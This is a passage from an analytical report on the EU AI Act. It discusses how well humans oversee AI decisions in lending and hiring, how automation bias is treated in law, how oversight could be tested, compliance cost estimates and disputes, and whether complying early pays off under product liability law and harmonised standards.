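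The arithmetic and most of the experiments apply to people who check individual outputs. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The findings are much weaker evidence about a person on the loop, who watches rejection rates and stops the system when those rates drift. This is a different task, and a person may do it well even if they judge individual cases poorly.

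### Green's critique of oversight rules

A rule that requires human oversight may do harm if people often fail as overseers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveys 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. The policies therefore legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms, Green argues, because an agency can point to the human check instead of fixing the system. Vendors and agencies can also escape accountability for the harm. In a private firm, the officer who signed a refusal could similarly take the blame for a bad model.

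Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm before adopting it and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. A lender has no comparable public body to approve its plans, but it could still require evidence that its oversight works. Walter (2023) similarly recommends, for AI in general, using human overseers only where they have proved effective in the case at hand. Neither proposal lets a company leave out a human overseer whom the law requires.

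One reply to critics is that they are judging badly designed oversight. Green acknowledges a counterexample from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff caught many of an algorithm's errors. Dividing the work may also help. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, though such comparisons cannot prove that the division caused the improvement. A lender could have software verify documents and calculate affordability while an officer assesses irregular income. This reply is persuasive for firms that test their designs, but it does not justify rules that merely require a person to be present.

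Independent audits can also catch errors, because an auditor can compare thousands of decisions and does not depend on an officer noticing each error. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) similarly recommends, based on the Joint Research Centre's experiment, continuous monitoring of AI-assisted outcomes and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. But an auditor that the firm chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient if it hopes to be hired again. Rotating auditors reduces this problem but loses some of their knowledge of the system.

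A firm can also use AESIA's idea of deliberate errors outside the test environment, by inserting them at random into its reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many they catch. This keeps reviewers attentive and identifies those who approve everything. Airport security does the same by projecting images of weapons onto luggage scans. Little research exists on how well this works for decisions about loans or jobs, but it would provide the evidence Green demands more directly than a training certificate would.

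Green's critique therefore applies to the AI Act only in part. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", so having a person present is not enough. Whether the requirement has any effect will depend on whether authorities check that oversight is effective.

### What it means to name automation bias in a law

Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to explicitly mention a cognitive bias. They found nothing in the Act's history that explains why it names only this bias. The article does not mention algorithm aversion, which the Joint Research Centre observed in the professionals it studied.

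A provider could read the duty as requiring only a warning in the manual, since the wording leaves room for that reading and no court has decided the point. Laux and Ruschemeier reject it because the article as a whole requires effective oversight, so they think the provider's measures must make the bias less likely. A warning alone would probably do little, given that professionals ignored the Joint Research Centre's warning.

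The Act also assigns the duty to a party that controls only some of the causes.

| Cause of automation bias | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Interface and presentation of the output | Provider |
| Information about the bias in the instructions | Provider |
| Workload and time per case | Deployer |
| Selection and training of overseers | Deployer |
| Accountability for the outcome | Deployer |

Automation bias occurs at the deployer's workplace, yet Article 26 does not mention it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers still share the responsibility, because the "competence, training and authority" that Article 26(2) requires of overseers must be read in light of Article 14. On this view, a lender that gives officers 15 seconds per file has not done its part, even if the vendor has done its own by designing a clear screen. The argument fits the purpose of both articles, so a lender would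 be wise to plan on that basis.

The Act names only automation bias, which may encourage the opposite error of rejecting correct outputs. A provider could show that it has addressed automation bias by designing its system to display warnings that its outputs may be wrong. Overseers would then overturn more outputs, which would harm the deployer and the people wrongly affected. If the warnings led overseers to overturn 5% of correct outputs instead of 3%, they would add about 20 errors per 1,000 cases. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislator may have accepted this because it preferred human mistakes to a transfer of power to machines.

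A breach would be difficult to prove because bias shows only in a pattern of decisions, so one wrong decision does not show that an overseer was biased. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts would have to rely on psychologists, who could examine the information overseers received and the time stamps on their decisions.

Sometimes nobody can say what the right decision would have been. In one of the paper's examples, a vendor sets a minimum selection rate for minority groups at 80% of the rate for the most successful group. A tool invites three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. The employer has numerical evidence of unfairness, but the difference is one person. A recruiter who decides that the result is fair may have deferred to the tool or exercised reasonable judgement.

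Laux and Ruschemeier also see a gap in the exemptions from high-risk classification. If the person whose review keeps a tool exempt simply accepts its findings, the tool in effect makes the decision, but Article 14 does not apply to it. They suggest that providers should have to consider automation bias before claiming an exemption. They also want harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research on how people interact with AI, so that the required measures change with the evidence. The draft oversight standard of August 2026 partly addresses this by covering testing for automation bias.

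### How an authority could test oversight

Tests of human oversight could range from a checklist to an experiment, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*. A checklist might cover whether somebody has told the overseers that they tend to trust the system too much, whether they are adequately trained, and whether there is a stop button. This is quick and cheap, but a lender could pass even if its officer has never disagreed with the system's score.

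In an experiment, overseers would supervise the system for a set period while the tester measured how many faulty outputs they detected and how accurately they overrode them. The tester could also compare several designs. This measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it requires experts in psychology, and the results may not apply to other workplaces. It is also unclear whether a firm would have to repeat the test after every software update or staff change. The paper suggests using the checklist first and an experiment where the answers are inconclusive. It warns that without testable standards almost any arrangement could pass, because a firm can always justify its choice afterwards.

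Most lenders could run a modest test of how well their officers catch errors. A lender could mix 100 files with known errors and 400 files with known correct results into the officers' work over several months. If the officers caught 50 of the errors and overturned 12 of the correct results, the lender could estimate a detection rate of 50%, plus or minus 10 percentage points, and a false alarm rate of 3%, plus or minus about 1.7 points. At six minutes per file, the test would take 50 hours. Without planted errors, the officers would have to read about 5,000 real files to encounter 100 errors, and the lender would not know which files contained them.

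The lender must make sure no test file leads to a real letter or an entry in a credit register. It should also put only a few faulty files in each batch, because officers who notice that a fifth of a batch is faulty will be more alert than usual. The lender can ask officers to judge some files before they see the score, to find out whether the system misleads them or they lack the knowledge. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes measuring automation bias this way, by counting how often people abandon a correct judgement for the system's wrong one.

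No EU law sets a minimum detection rate, so neither the lender nor an authority can say whether catching 50% of errors is enough. It is more useful to compare the results after officers' review with those of the system alone. If officers add more errors than they remove, the lender should limit the review to uncertain and contested cases, or require a second opinion before a change. It cannot just remove the officers, because without them the decisions may fall under the prohibition in Article 22 of the GDPR.

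An officer who works conscientiously but doubles the number of errors can still satisfy that article, because it does not require a person's influence to improve the decisions. Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies, an authority could object that such oversight is ineffective.

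## What compliance costs and whether it deters automation

Complying with the AI Act has four costs for a firm: preparing the system before launch, updating its documents and controls each year, paying the people who oversee it, and losing some of the savings that full automation would have brought. Published estimates mostly cover preparation and upkeep, although the wages and lost savings can be much larger for a lender or an employer. All estimates for the high-risk duties are forecasts, because those duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

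Overseers' wages and lost savings overlap. If a lender keeps an officer only because the law requires one, the officer's wage is the saving it has lost, and adding the two would count the same money twice. But lost savings also include income lost to a delayed launch and the whole benefit of automating a process that the firm instead leaves manual. Not every overseer's wage is a cost of the AI Act, because many lenders would keep someone to decide borderline cases anyway, and Article 22 of the GDPR already gives them a reason to.

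### What the Commission estimated for one system

The European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has the most detailed figures. The Brussels think tank CEPS and two partners did the research for it in late 2020. They assumed an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop and priced most of the work at €32 an hour. Most experts at a workshop for the study thought this rate was too low for AI specialists.

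| Requirement | Estimated cost per system |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Provision of information | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is about 17% of the development cost. Because firms already do some of this work, the researchers expected the additional cost to fall to €18,629 by 2025.

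The cost estimate for human oversight consists of a tenth of a data scientist's time (€6,400 a year), €500 for software, and €864 for 27 hours of administrative work. That pays for about 16 hours of supervision a month. Under the lender's lighter design, officers read a tenth of the applications, which takes 200 hours a month and costs €96,000 a year at €40 an hour. Checking every application would cost ten times as much. The researchers acknowledged that they did not know what kind of oversight would count as meaningful, so their figure is largely a placeholder.

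The Commission's own 2021 impact assessment, on the Council of the EU's website, used only some of these figures. It left out robustness and accuracy because a firm has to make its product work anyway, and it treated human oversight as an operating cost for the system's user. The other three requirements together cost roughly €10,000. The Commission reduced this to between €6,000 and €7,000 because firms would do some of the work regardless.

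A summary table in the European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* lists the €6,000 to €7,000 as a one-off cost, plus €5,000 to €8,000 a year. The supporting study gives its €29,277 as an annual cost. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's assessments, gave this assessment a negative opinion at one stage.

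The Commission expected compliance to cost €100 million to €500 million across the EU by 2025, plus about €100 million for verification. These totals exclude human oversight, so they are a poor guide to what it costs to keep people in a process.

| Cost | Supporting study | Impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Work before launch | Included | Included, except robustness work and setting up quality management |
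| Yearly upkeep | €71,400 for quality management | Fees for repeat audits |
| Overseers' wages | A tenth of one post | A tenth of one post, left out of the EU total |
| Savings lost | Mentions delayed launches but gives no figure | No figure |

### Quality management

A provider's largest compliance cost can be its quality management system, the procedures that govern how it designs, tests and maintains its products. For a firm with 100 employees and no such system, the European Commission's supporting study estimates that setting one up and taking a single product through assessment would cost €193,000 to €330,050. Upkeep adds €71,400 a year, including €62,400 for one full-time employee. A firm that only has to upgrade an existing system would pay €117,750 to €174,800. Its upkeep would probably cost less than the study's table suggests, because it already employs someone to do that work.

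These figures come largely from interviews with one expert in health software at Philips, although six of the 11 people who answered a workshop survey considered them the most realistic. The figures include outside audits, which most providers of hiring and credit-scoring tools will not need because the Act lets them assess their own systems. The initial cost for a firm starting from nothing falls to about €125,000 to €225,000 without the audits and the outside review of documents.

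Compliance costs burden small providers most. The study's lowest first-year estimate includes about €105,000 that does not depend on the number of employees, which is more than the €69,000 a year that the impact assessment gives as the average value added of a microenterprise. The Act allows microenterprises to use a simplified quality management system, and in 2025 the Commission proposed extending this to all small and medium-sized firms.

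A vendor with 100 customers can spread its compliance costs across all of them. A retail chain that builds a hiring tool for its own use counts as the provider under the Act and bears those costs alone, so it has a reason to buy a tool instead.

Industry groups quote higher figures. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a trade association, said in March that a small or medium-sized developer could face up to €319,000 in initial costs and up to €150,000 a year after that. The €319,000 matches the supporting study's maximum for a firm with 50 employees and no quality management system. It already includes the first year's upkeep and the cost of a full-time compliance post. The study's own table scales that post with the size of the firm, which would lower the maximum to about €287,000. The €150,000 is more than twice the study's figure for annual upkeep.

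DIGITALEUROPE also mentions initial costs of €600,000, including certification and staff, which it says would reduce small firms' profits by 30% to 40%. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, uses similar figures for a company with 50 workers. These figures are projections. The GDPR offers a rough comparison. In a survey cited in the impact assessment, the first-year cost of complying with the GDPR exceeded €10,000 at 40% of small and medium-sized firms and €50,000 at 16%.

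### The range of €23,850 to €40,400

Press articles often give the cost of compliance as €23,850 to €40,400 per system. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes the range to the European Commission but does not name a document. The range does not match the per-system totals in the 2021 impact assessment, the supporting study or the Commission's 2025 estimate of savings, and its origin is unclear.

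According to Mills, the range measures the additional cost for high-risk systems that already have to meet product-safety and quality-management rules, and other systems would cost more. The range might therefore suit a maker of medical devices, but not a start-up selling its first CV-ranking tool. It also doesn't cover what a deployer pays its overseers, so it is a poor basis for a firm's budget.

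### The dispute over the total in 2021

The Center for Data Innovation, part of the US think tank ITIF (2021), published a much higher total in July 2021, saying that the Act would add 17% to all spending on AI and cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. The 17% came from a study by CEPS, which replied in September with *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). CEPS objected that the main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which its study had assumed to be 10% of AI systems, and that firms already do some of the required work.

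The totals below add up the supporting study's yearly estimates for the EU from 2021 to 2025, using the higher of two market forecasts. They show how much each assumption affects the result.

| Assumption | Total for 2021–2025 |
|---|---|
| The duties cover all AI systems, and firms do none of the work already | €31.3 billion |
| The duties cover 10% of systems, and firms do none of the work already | €3.1 billion |
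| The duties cover 10% of systems, and firms already do part of the work | €2.4 billion |
| As in the previous row, plus conformity assessment | €4.4 billion |

Nearly all of the gap therefore comes from the share of systems that count as high-risk. Using the lower market forecast also reduces the €31.3 billion figure to €13.6 billion.

ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center's paper, agreed that the debate depended on this share. The Center had counted sectors worth about 35% of the economy as high-risk. Applying 35% to the highest estimate would give about €11 billion, but the Act regulates particular uses within a sector, so CEPS had the better argument. CEPS's 10% was still an assumption, and the true share remains unknown.

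CEPS was less convincing when it criticised the Center's estimate that a small firm needing a quality management system would pay up to €400,000. It suspected that the Center had simply added a year's upkeep to the set-up cost, but that is a reasonable way to calculate the first year's cost, and the supporting study gives a maximum of €401,450 on the same basis. CEPS was right that a firm with an existing system would pay less.

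Mueller and the Commission also disagreed about whether to count the cost of quality management. Commission staff said that most companies making AI systems already had a quality management system, so including it would be "misleading". Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act*, pointed out that the Commission had excluded some of the supporting study's cost categories, and that the Center had missed this. A figure from "the Commission" is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether it comes from the Commission's own document or the supporting study.

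Both sides expected the law to apply much sooner, so their totals for the years up to 2025 are out of date, but the €31 billion figure still appears in headlines.

### What the AI Omnibus saves

In November 2025 the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimated that the proposed AI Omnibus would save €297.2 million to €433.2 million a year. The estimate no longer matches the law, because Parliament and the Council kept two duties that it assumed would end. It included €222.75 million from ending firms' AI literacy duty, at €1,000 for each of about 222,750 companies using AI, and €148,500 from ending the registration of exempt systems. Without these two items, the saving falls to about €74 million to €210 million a year, although the softer literacy duty may also save firms something.

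Almost all of the remaining saving comes from postponing the high-risk duties. The Commission assumed that without harmonised standards the costs it had estimated in 2021 would be 34% higher, which comes to €68 million to €204 million a year.

The 34% figure is weak because it comes from a survey of companies in the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for preparing early for the Act, and 40% of respondents gave no figure. Of all respondents, 20% expected costs to rise by more than 80% without standards, 13% expected a rise of 50% to 80%, and 27% expected a rise of 20% to 50%. The average is 34% only if those who gave no figure are counted as expecting no increase. Excluding them raises the average to about 57% and the saving to between €113 million and €340 million. The percentages would also fit a sample of only 15 respondents.

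Firms will keep this saving only if the standards are ready when the duties begin. The AI Omnibus does not reduce what deployers pay overseers after that, because it left Article 14's oversight requirements unchanged.

### Whether the rules deter firms from automating

Eurostat found that AI use rose in 2025 to a fifth of EU enterprises with at least ten employees. This makes a general retreat from AI implausible, but it is little evidence of what is happening to high-risk automation, because a firm that writes advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that automates loan decisions. The figures also cannot show how fast use would have grown without the Act.

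Some companies predicted a deterrent effect before the Commission proposed the law. In the public consultation, some respondents warned that requiring human oversight could discourage fully automated technologies in Europe, particularly where people are too slow or cost much more than the machine. Some interviewees in the Commission's supporting study said they might avoid making regulated systems. Yet according to the impact assessment, more than three quarters of companies did not explicitly mention the costs of regulation. At least 14% of small and medium-sized firms and 13% of large ones raised compliance costs in their position papers.

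Such statements are good evidence of what companies worry about but weaker evidence of what they will do. A company that hopes to change a law has a reason to exaggerate the law's effects, and a manager may blame regulation when a project fails because it had too few customers. Until December 2027, surveys can show only how firms are preparing for the high-risk duties or what effects they expect. If a lender reports that it has kept loan officers involved in its lending decisions, the cause may well be Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies. Researchers would learn more by asking firms which law led to such a decision and what they would have done without it.

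*The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) argues that fines based on a company's worldwide turnover could deter suppliers. At Microsoft, AI products covered by the Act account for less than 5% of turnover, so a fine could far exceed what the company earns from them. If US vendors held back products for this reason, European employers and lenders would have fewer tools. But Nagrath argues from incentives and gives no example of a withdrawn product. Nagrath also cites the maximum fine of 7% of turnover, which does not apply to breaches of the high-risk duties.

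If the study's €29,277 cost recurs every year, a process has to save about 60 hours of work a month, at €40 an hour, to cover it. A small firm that receives a few dozen job applications a month may therefore decide not to build its own high-risk tool. For the lender with 20,000 applications a month, the same sum hardly matters, but having an officer check every application would remove most of the labour savings. How strictly courts and authorities interpret human oversight will therefore affect large automated processes far more than paperwork costs will.

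Compliance costs also exclude the savings that firms lose when they give up automation. If the lender abandoned its lighter design and went back to having officers assess every application, it would lose €864,000 a year in savings but have no high-risk compliance costs. According to the supporting study, total compliance costs across the market also fall if investment moves away from regulated uses.

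The exemption for systems already on the market could encourage firms to automate sooner. It gives a vendor a reason to launch a hiring tool before December 2027 and then put off improvements, including some that would make the tool safer.

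## Whether early compliance pays for itself

Front-loaded compliance is work that a firm does to comply before a system is in use or before the law requires it. For example, a firm that does the AI Act's required work for a high-risk hiring or credit-scoring system in December 2026 spends the money a year before the duties apply. Supporters expect early work to pay for itself through fewer failures, lower fines and damages, more customers and greater legal certainty. That certainty is worth little if the rules change so much that the firm has to redo the work.

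### Who makes the argument

Most of those who argue for early compliance sell compliance advice or software. Morgan Lewis' *EU approves delays and other amendments to certain EU AI Act obligations* (2026), a law firm's briefing, recommends treating the AI Omnibus mainly as extra time to finish compliance work. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), written by lawyers and promoted by Microsoft, describes the delay as "More time – but not to relax". A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) warned the law firm's clients that compliance deadlines were approaching. FinTech Global's *Brussels delays high-risk AI rules, not the rulebook itself* reports that AscentAI, a software vendor, similarly advises firms to keep listing and classifying their AI systems.

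A commercial interest does not make the advice wrong. People with nothing to sell to compliance departments also value stable rules. Berjon's *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* argues that businesses invest where rules are legible and enforcement is predictable. This gives legislators a reason to write good rules, but it does not show that a firm gains by complying a year early. Casovan, an AI governance specialist quoted in HackerNoon's *EU's AI Omnibus*, thinks it is "too early to determine" the long-term financial impact of the AI Omnibus.

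A firm that has to comply by December 2027 needs to compare doing the work now with doing it just in time. The only benefits of doing it early are what it achieves in the months between and any reduction in the risk of missing the deadline. Advisers often compare complying with not complying instead, which makes early work look more valuable than it is.

### Fewer failures and lower fines

The AI Act's fines are a weak reason to start early. A lender that finishes in November 2027 is as safe from fines under the high-risk duties as one that finished in January, although a long record of serious work might reduce any later fine a little.

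The GDPR is a better reason to comply early, because it already applies. A lender that relies on doubtful consent for 18,000 automated decisions a month risks a fine now. If it fixes the consent form and records what its officers do, it reduces that risk and does part of its AI Act work. SBS, which sells software to banks, makes a similar point about DORA, the EU law on the digital resilience of financial firms, which has applied since January 2025.

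The evidence that early compliance work prevents failures is thin, since nobody can yet compare firms bound by the high-risk duties with firms that are not. The retail chain's hiring tool illustrates the possible benefit. Daily monitoring caught the tool's drift four weeks sooner and saved 93 hours of rereading, or about €3,700 at €40 an hour. That saving would not pay for a compliance programme. But monitoring also spared 216 older applicants a wrongful rejection, and a discrimination case brought by some of them could cost far more than the rereading.

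Early compliance work does not always reduce errors, because officers added in a hurry may overturn too many correct results. It is safer to start by testing the system and its reviewers. The EU's AI Omnibus removed one obstacle to such tests by letting firms process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to its preamble, providers can already use this permission to prepare for the high-risk duties.

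A provider can also test a system early in a regulatory sandbox, where an authority supervises the work. Participants who follow the agreed plan in good faith are safe from administrative fines, but they remain liable for any harm they cause. Member states now have until August 2027 to open at least one sandbox each, so a provider that needs one may have to wait.

### Liability for defective software

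Damages are a stronger reason for some firms to prepare. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products even if they were not careless. It expressly covers software, including software used over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers older ones.

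The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Under Article 10, however, a court must presume the defect if the claimant shows that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the risk of that damage. The court must also presume the defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence it has to disclose, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

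Suppose an AI system that controls lift doors closes them on a visitor's arm. If she shows that the software breached a mandatory rule meant to prevent such injuries, the court presumes that it was defective. Once the defect is established, the court also presumes that it caused the injury, because a crushed arm is typical of that kind of fault. The manufacturer can try to rebut both presumptions, but it will need test results and records, which are hard to produce years later if nobody kept them.

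The requirement has to be mandatory at the time relevant to the product. The AI Act's high-risk duties for lifts do not apply until August 2028, so the visitor could not rely on a breach of them in a case about a lift sold in 2027, though she could rely on existing lift safety law. Missing logs may later become expensive for manufacturers, because the AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs and the directive's preamble extends the presumption to products that lack the legally required means of logging.

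The complexity of AI may help a claimant even if no safety rules were breached. If proving the defect or the causal link would be excessively difficult despite the evidence disclosed, she only has to show that it is likely. One example in the preamble is having to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

Human oversight gives a manufacturer little protection against these claims. A warning that someone must watch the system cannot make a defective product safe. The manufacturer also owes the injured person the same compensation even if a third party, such as the customer's inattentive overseer, contributed to the harm, though it may be able to recover part of the money from that customer under national law. Manufacturers therefore have a financial reason to fix dangerous faults in the software before sale instead of relying on people to catch them.

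The directive helps much less in the usual cases of automated hiring and lending. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but excludes data used for professional purposes and property used exclusively for them. Discrimination and purely financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves. A rejected applicant would have to show a type of harm the directive covers, such as medically recognised psychological harm, and that a defect in the tool caused it. Applicants and borrowers will usually have a better claim under the GDPR or discrimination law.

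| Case | Does the new directive help the injured person? |
|---|---|
| AI-controlled lift doors injure a visitor | Yes |
| A faulty update deletes a customer's private photos | Yes, if recovering them costs money |
| A warehouse robot destroys its owner's stock | No, the stock is used only for business |
| A scoring model wrongly refuses a loan | Not for the refusal itself |
| A hiring tool rejects older applicants | Not for the discrimination itself |

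Under the new rules, a firm that only uses AI is not a manufacturer. Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian business owner, reads them the same way in the article *Neue Produkthaftung*. The retail chain could become a manufacturer if it substantially modified its tool outside the vendor's control and then put it into service.

Complying with safety rules does not guarantee protection from liability, because a product that meets them can still be defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The AI Act's exemption for systems already on the market does not change this, so a customer injured by a copy sold in 2028 could still claim that the software was defective.

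Member states have to write the directive into national law. Germany published its law on 27 October 2026, while Austria still had no government bill on 4 December, according to Januschewsky. The law firm Covington (2025) expects the directive to lead to more claims, and its updated tracker shows that national rules will differ. For instance, Germany's bill kept a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, while Finland's draft did not. A vendor that sells in both countries should plan for the stricter rule.

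### Harmonised standards and legal certainty

The AI Act often requires something "appropriate" without setting a figure. A provider that designs its own solution has to convince an authority that the solution is good enough. If the provider follows a harmonised standard whose reference the Commission has published in the Official Journal, the law presumes that the system meets the requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). An authority can still find a breach, but it has to show why following the standard was not enough.

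The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so meeting a quality management standard does not prove that people can oversee a system. It helps providers much more than deployers, because the standards describe providers' products and procedures. The retail chain cannot use its vendor's compliance with a standard to prove that its own recruiters have time to do their work.

On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced the first such reference, to the quality management standard EN 18286:2026 (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*). Most of the other standards were still in draft in the second half of the year. The dates below come from Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), except those for quality management and for DIN's consultation on human oversight.

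| Subject | Standard | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286:2026 | In the Official Journal since October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Public comments until 30 July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Public comments until 30 July 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Public comments until 20 August 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Public comments until 7 October 2026 |
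| Bias; data quality | prEN 18283; prEN 18284 | Public comments planned from September 2026 |

Writing the standards is slow because a committee has to agree on a draft, deal with public comments and put the text to a vote. The Commission must then decide whether to accept it. The range of uses also makes the standards hard to write. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, points out in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the same standards are supposed to work in healthcare, policing and education, and that a text suited to one may be almost meaningless in another.

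The wait for standards only partly excuses firms for doing nothing. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli argues that standards are voluntary and that firms can demonstrate compliance in other ways. Caroli considers the member states' delay in setting up enforcement more serious, because the Act cannot work without authorities. The point about standards is legally sound, but it does not help a small vendor that has to work out alone what an authority will accept.

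The high-risk duties will apply even if the standards are not ready. The Commission had wanted them to apply six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other tools were available. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Providers therefore know when they must comply but still do not know exactly what will count as proof of compliance.

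A firm that wants something to show its customers in the meantime may consider certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*, by the German data protection adviser Dr. Datenschutz, compares that standard with EN 18286:2026. Certification may improve a firm's procedures, but it does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. A firm that buys it mainly for legal certainty may have to pay for much of the work again.

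### What happened to firms that prepared early

In May 2026, *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus (Proposal November 2025)* (2026), from a seller of compliance kits, urged firms to prepare for the 2 August 2026 deadline and not count on a postponement. The advice was reasonable because that deadline was still law. Less than three months later, the AI Omnibus postponed the deadlines by 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 months for systems in Annex I products, giving firms that had waited more time to comply.

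The cost of complying early depends on what a firm bought. Spending €200,000 in August 2026 instead of December 2027 costs a firm about €19,500 at 8% interest. Upkeep can cost more. Running a quality management system for those 16 months costs €95,200, at the €71,400 a year assumed in the Commission's supporting study. The firm may get some use out of the work, but no authority could have required it during that time.

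The AI Omnibus does not compensate vendors for complying early, and its exemption for systems already on the market applies equally to vendors that did nothing. CMS's guide tells firms not to delay their compliance work, but also calls the exemption a "strategically valuable opportunity" to gain time. A vendor could reasonably follow both pieces of advice, but the opportunity to gain time weakens the case against delay.

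Still, most of the early movers' work remained useful, because the duties stayed largely the same in substance. Providers still need risk management, documentation, logs and human oversight. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an information site's guide to the changes, concludes that nothing already in force was rolled back. That is true of the dates, though the AI literacy duty became milder. Some providers' work is no longer needed. For example, a firm can discard the high-risk file it prepared for lift software if the narrower definition of a safety component now excludes that software. Providers that rely on an exemption no longer have to publish their reasons in the EU database.

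Raposo is much less satisfied, calling the changes "more cosmetic than real" and arguing that the delay only prolongs everyone's uncertainty. A provider could still be waiting for a usable standard when the new deadline arrives, and a start-up might still not know which assessment procedures apply to it. She thinks this uncertainty favours firms with enough lawyers, money and time.

Her criticism weakens the claim that early compliance gives firms certainty, particularly small ones. Waiting is still not always the better choice, because a firm that waits for perfect clarity may run out of time. One standard has been published since she wrote, so the delay has produced something, though not much.

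Banks reacted more warmly. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reported their relief in June, along with a reminder that the transparency rules for chatbots would still apply from August. DataIQ's *EU AI Act Delays Offer Financial Services More Time, Not Less Responsibility* describes "a welcome pause" that lets financial firms fit AI governance into the rules they already follow. A bank that uses the time this way still prepares early but avoids building a second set of committees and controls for the same model.

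Further changes are quite possible. Stan (2026) found that industry considered the simplification drive too slow, while digital rights groups thought it went too far (*Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*). With both sides dissatisfied and the Data Omnibus still under negotiation, a firm would be unwise to assume that every form it fills in today will still be valid in 2028.

### Customers and the experience with the GDPR

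Early compliance may win a vendor business if customers have to prove that they chose their supplier carefully. A retail chain that will need instructions, logs and help with explanations starting in December 2027 has good reason to ask for them before signing a three-year contract in early 2027. A vendor that cannot supply them may lose the sale. This is the best commercial argument for preparing early, but it applies much more to vendors than to firms that use AI internally, since job applicants, for example, rarely consider technical documentation when choosing an employer.

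In Cisco's 2024 *Data Privacy Benchmark Study*, organisations estimated that the benefits of their privacy work averaged 1.6 times its cost. But the respondents were privacy and security professionals judging their own field, and Cisco sells security products. The survey also does not compare firms that complied early with firms that complied on time.

Studies of what happened after the GDPR took effect in 2018 report less favourable results. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared companies that were more and less exposed to EU markets, and found that exposure to the law reduced profits by 8% and sales by 2% on average. Large technology companies were little affected, while small ones lost almost twice as much of their profits as the average firm.

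Investors also became more cautious, at least for a while. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared venture deals in the EU and the United States. After the GDPR took effect, the number of EU deals fell by 17.6% relative to US deals, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. These figures cover only the first months, when investors knew least about how authorities would apply the law.

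In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked the outside technology vendors that websites used. Shortly after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer vendors and were more likely to drop small ones, which made the vendor market 17% more concentrated. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018, although it persisted among advertising vendors.

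That last result matters for a small AI vendor hoping to win customers by complying early, because nervous buyers may prefer a famous supplier to a well-documented one. Good evidence of compliance could keep a small vendor under consideration, but it probably won't make the vendor look as safe as Microsoft. None of the three studies separates early from late compliance, and the GDPR governs data far beyond AI, so they are better evidence of who bears the cost of regulation than of when to comply.

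### Whether regulation pays for itself through innovation

A more ambitious version of the argument comes from environmental economics. *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (Porter and van der Linde, 1995) argues that well-designed regulation can make firms notice waste and develop better products, and that the gains, which it calls "innovation offsets", can exceed the cost of compliance. Similarly, a lender that documented its data might discover that it was paying for a credit database that did not improve its model.

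Later research supports part of the argument. *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (Jaffe and Palmer, 1997) found that American industries spent more on research after their compliance costs rose, but found little evidence that they obtained more patents. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2013), a review of two decades of work, found fairly good evidence that environmental regulation encourages innovation, but mixed evidence on whether this makes firms more competitive.

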